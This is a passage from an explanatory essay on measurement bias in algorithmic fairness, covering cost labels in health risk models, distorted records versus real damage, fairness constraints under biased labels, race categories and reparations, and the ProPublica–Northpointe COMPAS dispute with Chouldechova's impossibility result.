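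Tal calls this *target specification bias*, a mismatch between what decision-makers want to know and what the labels record. Doctors usually want to know what would happen if all patients received the same care, while the label records what happened under the care each patient got. Tal distinguishes this from using cost as a stand-in for illness, where the label and the target are different kinds of thing and a better label can solve the problem. Here both are deaths from pneumonia, and no hospital can record the deaths that would have occurred under different treatment. More data from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its doctors would go on treating people with asthma first. The developers found the likely explanation by talking to doctors.

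The same problem could arise in care management. A patient whose nurse keeps her diabetes under control may get a low risk score the next year because the care is working, as a weak pupil might after successful tutoring.

Tal suggests that developers follow the example of physicists who maintain atomic clocks. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore vary the density of atoms in a clock, use theory to estimate how it would run at zero density, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to report accuracy in the same way, relative to the quantity doctors care about and with a margin of error. This would be more honest than reporting how often a model matches its labels. But physicists understand caesium far better than anyone understands what would have happened to a patient at home, so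 the margins might be too wide to be much use.

Doctors would also have to choose the right hypothetical outcome, because the patients most likely to die under equal care aren't always those who would benefit most from help. The same is true of the pupils least likely to graduate. Tal accepts that doctors may need to compare several hypothetical outcomes, and that patients, insurers and hospitals may disagree about which ones matter.

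### Is cost ever the right target?

For some purposes, cost is clearly the right thing to predict. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims wants to know what patients will cost, however sick they are. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a proxy for need, while others want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. One organisation may do both. An insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to actuarial work. A cost score that is valid for actuarial work could mislead the nurses who manage patients' care.

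Obermeyer and colleagues accept that care management is partly meant to save money, and they call the manufacturer's choice of label reasonable. But total cost isn't the same as the amount a programme can save. A patient on a $90,000 cancer drug will need it whether or not a nurse telephones every week. A patient with diabetes might cost $12,000, of which $9,000 pays for a hospital stay that the nurse could have prevented. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing such emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In their experiments, the patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of that cost, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. The model trained on avoidable cost also selected more Black patients. Even an insurer interested only in savings would therefore have reason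 to change the label.

A harder objection is that every replacement for spending also distorts need. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* points out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. A count of conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Avoidable cost depends on who goes to an emergency department, so it understates the need of someone who stays at home in pain. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves write that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

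All of these labels have faults, so none should be called the truth, but that is a poor reason to keep total cost as the label. A hospital can compare how each label's faults affect which patients are chosen, and check one measure against others with different faults. Researchers have also reanalysed health data with latent variable models, which combine several imperfect measures. If the measures rank the sickest patients differently, the hospital at least knows which patients deserve a closer look.

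### Developments since 2019

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of bias beyond a single hospital, in models trained on a nationally representative American survey to predict high spending. It used statistical methods for mitigating bias to reduce the health gap among the top tenth of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues consider such methods unnecessary if developers change the label. Unlike a correction for race, a new label can help anyone who gets too little care, such as a white farm worker who lives two hours from a clinic.

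Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a partial remedy for developers whose only label is cost. They used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the hospital's records without exposing patients. One model predicted future cost from 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic details were removed. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients. Like neighbourhood in the arrest data, past spending improves predictions of the label partly because it reflects something other than the construct, in this case access to care. But a developer needs a separate measure of health to confirm that leaving out these features helps.

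Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Mullainathan worked, turned the study's lesson into advice for health organisations. Its *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells them to describe, before they use any data, the information an ideal algorithm would provide. UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* describes work that followed the study.

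It is harder to tell how far practice has changed. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include their improvements in a future version of the manufacturer's tool and to persuade its competitors to follow. Six years later, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers had mostly tried to reduce bias by adjusting models, training methods and cut-offs. It found few substantial efforts to deal with bias in the health data themselves.

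## Historical injustice: distorted records or real damage

In Obermeyer's study, Black patients were sicker than white patients on average, and their bills understated how sick they were. Past injustice may have caused both the extra illness and the misleading bills, but in different ways. Injustice can distort the record of a construct, as when poor access to care makes a sick patient look healthy on paper. It can also change the construct itself, as when damp housing gives a child asthma.

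### One gap, two explanations

Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take a university's entrance test, and 60 pass in group A and 40 in group B. Suppose also that everyone who passes is qualified, and that every qualified applicant in group A passes. Group B's lower pass rate could still come from a distorted test or from real damage.

| | Group A | Group B, distorted test | Group B, real damage |
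|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pass the test | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Really qualified | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified but fail | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The university sees only the number of passes, which is 40 for group B in either case. If the test is distorted, it fails a third of group B's qualified applicants, perhaps because its reading passages are about skiing holidays. If the damage is real, the test is accurate, but 20 people who would otherwise have been qualified are not, perhaps because their schools had no chemistry teacher.

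A university with a distorted test should change the test or look for other evidence of ability. It has reason to do so regardless of history, because it is turning away 20 people who could do the course. If the damage is real, a better test would produce the same result. The remedy is then to repair the damage with better schools or a preparatory year, usually on the grounds that society owes these applicants something.

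Admitting equal numbers from each group isn't a complete remedy in either case. To admit 60 people from group B, the university has to take 20 of the 60 who failed the test. If the test is distorted, a third of those who failed are qualified, so about seven of 20 chosen at random would be qualified, whereas none would be if the damage is real.

The two effects can also occur together. Group B might have 50 qualified applicants, ten of whom the test misses.

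Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish "statistical bias", a systematic mismatch between the world and the data, from "societal bias", objectionable social structures that appear even in accurate data. Credit files can have statistical bias because they cover only loans from formal institutions, and immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses redlining, in which American lenders and officials marked Black neighbourhoods as unfit for mortgages, as its example of societal bias. Redlining changed where people live, so a perfectly accurate housing register would still show its effects. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a perfect measure of crime would eliminate only statistical bias.

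### Construct space and observed space

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave computer scientists a formal way to describe the problem. Their *construct space* contains people as they really are in the respects that matter for a decision, such as an applicant's perseverance. The *observed space* contains the records that stand in for those qualities, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The *decision space* contains the results, such as offers and rejections. An algorithm has only the records to work from, but Friedler and colleagues define a process as fair if people who are similar in the construct space get similar decisions.

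Nobody can check this directly, so a designer has to assume something about the construct space. One assumption is "what you see is what you get". If *d(p, q)* is the real difference between two people *p* and *q*, and *d̂(p, q)* is the difference between their records, it requires that for every pair

*|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε*

where *ε* is a small number such as 0.01.

The other assumption is "we're all equal", which is about groups:

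*W(A, B) < ε*

Here *W* is the smallest average distance that members of group A would have to move in the construct space for their group to have the same distribution of qualities as group B. Individuals can differ by any amount, as long as the two groups have nearly the same distribution.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption justifies a college in treating applicants with similar records similarly. Suppose two applicants differ by two points in ability. If the records change the difference between any two people by at most one point, these applicants' records differ by at most three. If the college's scoring changes the difference by at most one more point, their scores differ by at most four. A yes-or-no decision breaks this guarantee, because nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

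Under the assumption "We're all equal", the college can justify giving both groups the same mix of decisions. Friedler and colleagues call a process discriminatory if it pushes groups apart, or together, by much more than it distorts differences within each group. If the groups start with the same mix of ability and end with the same mix of offers, the process hasn't pushed them apart or together, so it isn't discriminatory by this definition.

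Each policy fails if its assumption is false. Equal admission rates treat people of equal ability differently if the test is accurate. If the test is distorted, treating similar scores similarly reproduces the distortion in the offers. If the test is distorted and the groups also differ in ability, as when group B has 50 qualified applicants, equal rates admit too many people from group B and selection by test score admits too few.

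More test results would only give the university more precise estimates of the 60% and the 40%. They would not show whether "what you see is what you get" or "we're all equal" holds, because the first is an assumption about how the records relate to the construct space, and the second is about how two groups compare within that space.

Friedler and colleagues call these assumptions "worldviews", which makes them sound more like matters of faith than they are. Whether a particular test understates a group's ability is a factual question, and evidence other than the scores can help answer it. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American candidates.

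### Equal at birth or equal at eighteen

A more serious objection is that "we're all equal" can mean either that the groups are equally qualified now or that they would have been if they had grown up in equal conditions. Friedler and colleagues noticed this but used one assumption for both because the mathematics is the same. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) replies that the moral reasons differ. It adds a *potential space*, which contains people's innate potential, and uses the term "life's bias" for whatever makes groups with equal potential end up with unequal abilities. Measurement bias enters later, between abilities and records.

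Whether a record is distorted depends partly on the choice of construct. Suppose poor schools have lowered the share of group B that is really qualified to 40%. The test then accurately measures what applicants can do at eighteen. But if the university says it selects for innate potential, the same test is badly distorted, because it gives applicants from poor schools lower marks than others with the same potential. The university can't tell whether its test is biased until it specifies which construct it means. Distorted records and real damage also have different practical consequences, regardless of the mathematics. Qualified students whom the test missed can start the course in September, while those whose schools taught them poorly may need a year of chemistry first.

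Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have quietly allowed men to pay late, in which case the records overstate how reliably men repaid. Or more women than men may be single parents, who find repayment harder. People aren't responsible for a lender's favouritism or for social structures that leave women to raise children alone, so requiring equal lending rates may seem right in both cases.

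Hertweck and colleagues argue against this moral rule, although they accept that it is the natural one. Some group differences that come from upbringing may not be unjust. On some views, for example, parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories, even if this is more common in one culture than another.

Equal rates can be wrong even when the injustice is beyond dispute. In one hypothetical case, discrimination has forced a group to live beside chemical factories, and the pollution makes a severe disorder more common among its children. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs it. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 children in the polluted group would have the disorder, and 10 in every 1,000 elsewhere. Treating 20 per 1,000 in each group would leave ten children in the polluted group with the disorder and give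 migraines to ten children elsewhere who didn't need treatment.

The example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't settle cases like university admission, because a rejected applicant usually wants the place, whereas nobody in the example wants the treatment without needing it. In another example from Hertweck and colleagues, rescue drones save far more people per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs, and one group mostly lives in the suburbs by choice. They think fairness requires more equal chances of rescue here, even though no past injustice caused the gap, but they admit that this case is less secure. Together the examples suggest that a designer needs to know what a decision does for people as well as what caused the gap.

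In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns asks why the organisation that runs the algorithm should get to choose the assumption. A bank that assumes "what you see is what you get" settles a dispute about its own past lending in its own favour. Binns suggests that decision-makers who see how much they would have to assume might reasonably decide not to use machine learning at all.

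### Accurate predictions of unjust outcomes

If the damage is real, developers may need a model that records it faithfully. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) recommends that the model capture an unjust gap accurately and that decision-makers adopt a rule that corrects it. The pollution example fits this well, since doctors couldn't treat the higher rate of illness if they hid it.

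The proposal depends on the people who set the rule. In *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, Genin and Zezulka compare two ways to use a forecast of long-term unemployment. Belgium gives priority to jobseekers at high risk. An Austrian plan concentrated support on people with middling prospects and gave only limited help to those with the best and worst prospects. Suppose employment offices used to send women on less effective courses, which kept them unemployed for longer. An accurate model will give women a high risk score. That score gets them help under the Belgian policy, but under the Austrian plan it can deny them help again, and the next records will confirm the forecast. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the records would be accurate but would partly reflect the help people had received.

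### When a fairness constraint raises accuracy

Developers often train a model under a *fairness constraint*, which requires it to satisfy a parity metric. The model's measured accuracy usually falls, and many researchers have concluded that fairness requires giving up some accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that this reasoning is inconsistent, because researchers add the constraint when they suspect that the labels are biased, but then use the same labels to measure the loss of accuracy.

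Suppose a firm trains a model to choose designers based on their portfolios. The training data covers 800 past applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and the same share of each group is qualified. The labels are past judgements by managers, who were right about group A but marked half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong portfolio | 480 | 120 |
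| Of these, qualified | 384 | 96 |
| Of these, labelled qualified | 384 | 48 |
| Weak portfolio | 320 | 80 |
| Of these, qualified | 64 | 16 |
| Of these, labelled qualified | 64 | 8 |

In group B, most people with strong portfolios have the label "unqualified", so a model that fits the labels rejects the whole group. If the firm requires *equal opportunity*, people with the favourable label must have the same chance of selection in each group. The model then can't reject everyone in group B without also rejecting everyone in group A, which would cause hundreds of errors. It makes the fewest errors by accepting strong portfolios from both groups, which selects 86% of the people labelled qualified in each.

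| Model | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against true qualification |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78.4% | 72.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 76.0% | 80.0% |

The firm would measure a loss of 2.4 percentage points when it had really gained 7.2.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, some of group B's qualified people are mislabelled, some people are missing from the data, or both. If *r* is group B's share of the population and *η* is the error rate of the best possible model, equal opportunity recovers that model whenever

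*(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0*

and

*(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0*

where *β₁* and *β₀* are the shares of group B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the data, and *ν* is the share of the remaining qualified people whom someone has mislabelled. Both conditions hold for any amount of such bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best model errs less than a quarter of the time. Group A then supplies enough good labels to keep the model honest about group B.

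Other constraints can rule out the best model. In the example, this model selects 27% of the people labelled unqualified in group A and 50% in group B, because many of those in group B are really qualified, so a requirement of equal error rates would exclude it. A requirement of equal selection rates would allow it, but not if half of group B's qualified applicants were missing from the data instead of mislabelled. The model would then select 60% of group A and only 50% of the remaining members of group B.

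The proof assumes that the groups are equally qualified and that labeling mistakes affect group B's qualified members at random, regardless of their portfolios. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to other kinds of data and model, provided that the most accurate model on the original data is fair and meets a robustness condition. Neither result helps a firm find out whether its labels are biased. If poor art schools had really halved the share of qualified people in group B, the firm would have the same data, but the labels would be correct and the firm would lose 2.4 points by applying the constraint.

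Wick and colleagues tested the idea on the COMPAS data. They treated recorded reoffending as the truth, corrupted some of the labels, and trained models on the corrupted data. When they selected cases so that both groups had equal rates of reoffending, models with more equal selection rates were less accurate on the corrupted labels but more accurate on the original ones. When they left the groups' reoffending rates unequal, constraining the models to have more equal selection rates reduced accuracy on the original labels at low levels of corruption and improved it only when the corruption was severe. They concede that a fair model can more easily be accurate when the true labels are fair, but note that fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since random guessing is also fair.

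Deliberately corrupted labels are weak evidence about the errors managers or police officers make. *ABCFair* (2024) used a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate against the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best by the usual test did worse on the unbiased labels. This is stronger evidence, although it comes from a single dataset.

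Researchers disagree about which constraint to use. In the experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), only criteria that did not use the labels could control label bias. This seems to conflict with Blum and Stangl's case for equal opportunity, probably because the two works assume different kinds of error. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) likewise finds that different criteria withstand different faults in the data. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined Wick and colleagues' work, reports that one way of reweighting training data corrected for a skewed sample but not for biased labels. Developers therefore need a theory of how the records became distorted before they choose a correction.

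Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy presumes the two are opposed and seldom defends the moral assumptions behind its mathematics. The results on biased labels support this objection, but the trade-off is real when the labels are correct and the groups differ.

### Putting a figure on housing discrimination

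Some researchers want to measure an injustice so that someone can repair it. *Beyond Fairness* (So et al., 2022) studies American mortgage lending. Lending models normally take a family's income and wealth as given, and refusing people who have little of either counts as fair. The paper argues that this ignores how redlining, contracts that barred Black families from buying houses in white areas, and predatory loans left those families with less wealth. It uses historical census data and recent mortgage data to show how housing discrimination gave racial groups different starting points, then estimates the cost of reparations through lending.

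The proposal suits damage that is real. Suppose a family wants a $300,000 house and the bank requires a $60,000 deposit, but the family has saved only $20,000. The bank's record of the family's savings is correct. Changing the model to approve the loan anyway would leave the family with a larger debt and higher monthly payments. A $40,000 grant would replace some of the wealth that earlier generations never had the chance to build.

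Any such estimate needs its own measurement model, because nobody can observe how much wealth a family would have had without discrimination. The loss is the difference between that amount and the family's wealth today. Two possible proxies are the whole gap between Black and white wealth and the number of refused mortgages. Both could be useful, but they measure different injustices. The wealth gap includes the effects of unequal wages and schools, while the count of refused mortgages leaves out families who never applied because they knew they would be refused.

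### Race as a stand-in for exposure to racism

Reparative programmes and fairness checks both require data on group membership, usually taken from a column labelled "race". In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like blood type, when it is a product of institutions and of how people treat one another. They draw on sociologists who distinguish several meanings of the word, including the group a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, and the race that strangers take them to be.

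People perceived as the same race can have different family histories, and which of the two matters depends on the injustice. Suppose two men both tick "Black" on a form. One is a surgeon who moved from Nigeria to Chicago last year, and the other is a bus driver whose grandparents couldn't get a mortgage there in 1950. A police officer who stops drivers by their appearance may treat them alike, so in a study of traffic stops, the race that officers perceive is a reasonable proxy for exposure to racism. For a programme to compensate for redlining, the ticked box is a poor proxy because only the bus driver's family suffered that loss, and records of where the grandparents lived would be better.

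In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers from a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. They found that researchers used inconsistent ideas of race, sometimes within one analysis. Few explained how they had chosen their categories, and fewer still justified the choice. So researchers who look for measurement error in arrests or spending may be sorting people by a measure of race they haven't examined.

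Errors in recorded race can hide a gap as well as exaggerate one. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of the applicants its staff perceive as Black and 10% of everyone else, and a tenth of each perceived group ticks the other group's box. If the two groups were equally large, a study using self-reported race would find refusal rates of 28% and 12%, understating the difference by a fifth.

Jacobs adds that categories can shape the society they are supposed to describe. If a website requires users to choose one of two genders to open an account, its data will list every user as one or the other. Dropping racial categories would avoid this problem, but then nobody could show that a lender refuses Black applicants more often. It is better to keep the category and state which aspect of race it records and why that aspect matters to the injustice in question.

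### Testimony and numbers

Some critics doubt that injustice should be quantified. Malik warns that researchers who choose numbers over qualitative methods give up narrative understanding and "risk delegitimizing lived experience". Malik borrows an example from the researcher Michael Quinn Patton, whose granddaughter's hospital file records her weight and the length of the labour but nothing about what her birth meant to the family. Similarly, a mortgage file may record the date of a refusal, but not that the family stopped looking for a house or that a daughter changed schools.

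An official formula for measuring a historical injustice may leave out some of the harm, but the greater danger is that people may treat it as the test of whether the injustice happened. For example, a woman may remember a bank manager turning her father away at the door. Because he never got to apply, a formula based on applications would put her family's loss at zero. Her testimony would then seem to conflict with the data, although the data never covered what she saw.

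Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, an American employer may have to answer for its hiring if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If 60% of one group and 40% of another pass a test, the ratio is two-thirds, which is below that threshold. Hertweck and colleagues cite research from 2020 which found that companies selling hiring software treat the rule as a hard constraint. A vendor that meets the threshold may stop asking whether its tool measures ability equally well in both groups.

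The same rule also supports the reply to the critics. A rejected applicant can describe one interview but can't see the other 500, so the rates may be the only sign that her experience was part of a pattern. This is one reason claims for redress often need figures. Another is that a government that agrees to pay has to budget a specific sum.

The sum doesn't have to measure each person's loss, however. In 1988 the United States agreed to pay $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War, after a federal commission had heard more than 750 witnesses. A man who had lost a farm got the same amount as a woman who had been a baby in the camps, and neither had to prove what they had lost.

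## Fairness as a construct with competing measures

Fairness is a construct, and a parity metric is one way to operationalize it. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is fair, and researchers run into this problem when they try to measure whether an algorithm is fair. The same disagreement could arise over the $20,000 that the US government paid to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during World War II. A man who had lost a farm through internment might have called the flat payment unfair because a woman who had been a baby in the camps had lost less. She might have replied that the government had wronged them both in the same way and owed them the same apology.

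### The argument from contested values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the long quarrel among computer scientists over fairness formulas is really about values. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fairness is an unobservable construct. A court's files contain scores, arrests and sentences, and people have to infer from these whether the scores are fair.
2. Fairness is "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on the context and sometimes conflict.
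3. Different parity metrics operationalize different understandings of fairness.
4. Nobody can judge whether a metric is valid without knowing which understanding it is supposed to capture.
5. People who defend rival metrics are therefore disagreeing about values, even when they argue in mathematics.

Jacobs and Wallach want the disagreement about fairness to be explicit, because defendants and patients can join an argument about values more easily than one about conditional probabilities.

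The phrase "essentially contested" comes from philosophy. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referee. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does. They can give good reasons, but no rule settles how much speed counts compared with direction.

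For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if people use it to praise an achievement with several parts, they can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as success. They must also know that others dispute their use of it. One of his examples is social justice, for which he finds two rival descriptions: people get what they have earned, or everyone who does their share gets what they need for a decent life. A head teacher with one free place on a summer course could give it to the pupil who worked hardest or to the one who will fail without it, and call either choice fair.

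Gallie saw that people in such a dispute might be using one word for two different things. To rule this out, he added that the rivals must all trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and that their competition must plausibly help to sustain or improve what the example achieved. Jacobs and Wallach cite Gallie without checking whether fairness meets these conditions. Fairness in the courts may meet the first, since both sides would probably appeal to a tradition of equal treatment before the law. But *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) reports that different disciplines sometimes use the same term for ideas that only partly overlap or are merely close to each other. If a statistician and a lawyer mean different things by "fair", separate terms may help them more than a debate about values.

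Jacobs and Wallach need only show that people hold different understandings of fairness and that the right metric depends on which one they hold. Their argument doesn't rely on most of Gallie's theory, including his claim that no argument could ever resolve such a dispute.

They also accept that people can share an understanding of fairness and disagree only about how to operationalize it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticizes a fairness measure that tolerates severe discrimination as long as it affects few people. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in general but only 10% of older Black women, who make up 1% of applicants. A metric that multiplies the 50-percentage-point gap by the group's share of applicants gives 0.5, the same score as a one-point gap that affects half of all applicants. An official who believes in equality and uses this metric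 has operationalized that belief badly, and can correct the mistake without changing their values.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

The best test of the argument is the dispute over COMPAS that began in May 2016, when ProPublica published its investigation of the tool. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for defendants in Broward County. It treats any score above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

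| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged | 805 | 349 |

Among defendants who had no new arrest, ProPublica found that COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

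Northpointe found that, among the defendants COMPAS had flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups. The company concluded that its tool was unbiased. It dismissed ProPublica's error counts as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

This fits Jacobs and Wallach's account well. ProPublica had itself reported that flags were about equally reliable for both groups, so the two sides weren't arguing about that figure. A judge wants to know how seriously to take a high score, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to label him dangerous anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. More data wouldn't show whose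 point of view should count for more.

Some of the dispute, however, was about facts. Critics said that ProPublica had set its threshold too low. Anyone with the data could check this objection, and the gap in error rates persisted at a higher threshold. Northpointe also argued that an unbiased rule would produce this gap when two groups have different score distributions. Mathematics can help assess this claim about what can be inferred from unequal error rates.

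### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four statistics of any such tool are tied together:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

*FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flags. *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom it doesn't flag. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group with a new arrest.

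The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p × (1 − FNR)* of the group. For each correct flag there are *(1 − PPV)/PPV* wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flags, and dividing by *1 − p* converts this to a share of the people without a new arrest.

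Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people with a new arrest in each. Yet the tool is more than twice as likely to flag a person without a new arrest in group A as in group B. No adjustment can remove this gap while PPV and FNR stay the same. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if everyone the tool flags goes on to have a new arrest.

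According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of researchers reached this conclusion independently. One group, which included Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, proved a similar result for scores. Kleinberg had hoped to find a tool that satisfied both sides.

Northpointe was therefore right that, given the arrest figures, its tool couldn't have had both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, but that doesn't mean the company chose the right property to keep. Chouldechova calculated that if flags in Broward County had to be equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and false positive rates also had to match, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to equalize both error rates and let the reliability of flags differ. When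 she reinterpreted the scores this way, 69% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. A judge would then have to remember that a flagged Black defendant was more likely to have a new arrest than a flagged white defendant. Broward officials told ProPublica that they had changed nothing in response to either its findings or the research.

The county could also have matched the false positive rates by wrongly flagging about 320 more white defendants, which would close the gap without making any Black defendant better off. This illustrates another of Jacobs and Wallach's criticisms, that parity metrics lack content validity for many understandings of fairness because they leave out justice. They mention the philosopher Richard Arneson's four conceptions of equal opportunity and estimate that parity metrics could capture one or two at most. A metric that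 compares groups also can't show whether the court should jail people for predicted crimes at all.

### The base rate is a recorded rate

In Chouldechova's data, *p*, the rate of recorded arrest, is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She concedes that the outcome that matters is reoffending, which nobody observes, and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She adds that fairness assessments based on such data may be misleading if police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other.

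The recidivism rate can also be an inaccurate measure of rearrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data processing had raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the positive predictive values, which Northpointe used, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica used.

Unrecorded offences could matter much more. In the example with two groups of 1,000, suppose that half of group B reoffends, just as in group A, but that the police catch only 300 of these 500 people. Suppose also that the tool flags 60% of the 200 who are not caught, the same share as of those who are. That is 120 people, which matches the number who seemed to be wrongly flagged. Everyone flagged in group B did reoffend, so the group's true false positive rate is zero and its true PPV is 100%. If the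 records for group A are complete, its false positive rate is still 40% and its PPV is still 60%. The tool's flags were equally reliable for both groups according to the records, but it treats group A far worse by both sides' standards.

The equation holds for any yes-or-no outcome, but if the true base rates are equal, it no longer rules out a tool that satisfies both sides. The recorded rates in Broward County are 12 percentage points apart, so the true rates would be equal if about 12% of the white defendants, and none of the Black defendants, had reoffended without an arrest. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors matter, but both used arrests to count errors, so neither measured how often the tool wrongly flags people who commit no crime.

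### Can anyone measure a value?

Malik reports Joshua Kroll's objection to treating values as constructs. The makers of the World Press Freedom Index, for example, could say that press freedom is a construct and that they measure it by proxies. Malik thinks it more precise to say that they hold a standard for how journalists should be able to work, and that they measure the obstacles to meeting it. Similarly, a court could adopt the standard that it should detain only dangerous people, then estimate how often it detains others.

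The objection has merit because much of the psychologists' method for validating a test doesn't work for a standard. A test of anxiety gains support when its scores match those of other anxiety tests. But if COMPAS scored as fair on ten fairness metrics, that wouldn't show that the standard behind them was right. The word "measure" can also suggest that a better instrument would settle the matter.

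Jacobs and Wallach can accept most of this, since they also conclude that choosing between standards means choosing between values. Content validity still applies once someone has chosen a standard. For example, a court that adopts the standard of detaining only dangerous people can check whether "no new arrest" is a good way to identify people who weren't dangerous. Kroll's wording seems better because it separates choosing a standard from measuring departures from it.

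### What naming the values leaves unsolved

Even if a judge and a defendant stated their values openly and agreed that both sets of values mattered, the false positive rates in the invented example would still be 40% and 17%. Jacobs and Wallach don't deny this, but their claim that the debate is about values can make the mathematics sound like a disguise for a disagreement about values. People arguing about values need the equation to work out how much of one good they must give up to get more of another.

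The harm from a gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Suppose a court gives everyone with a flag one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Chouldechova proves that, among defendants with no new arrest, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward rates, if a flag meant a year in jail and no flag meant none, Black defendants with no new arrest would get about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. If a flag meant a month, the difference would be about six days.

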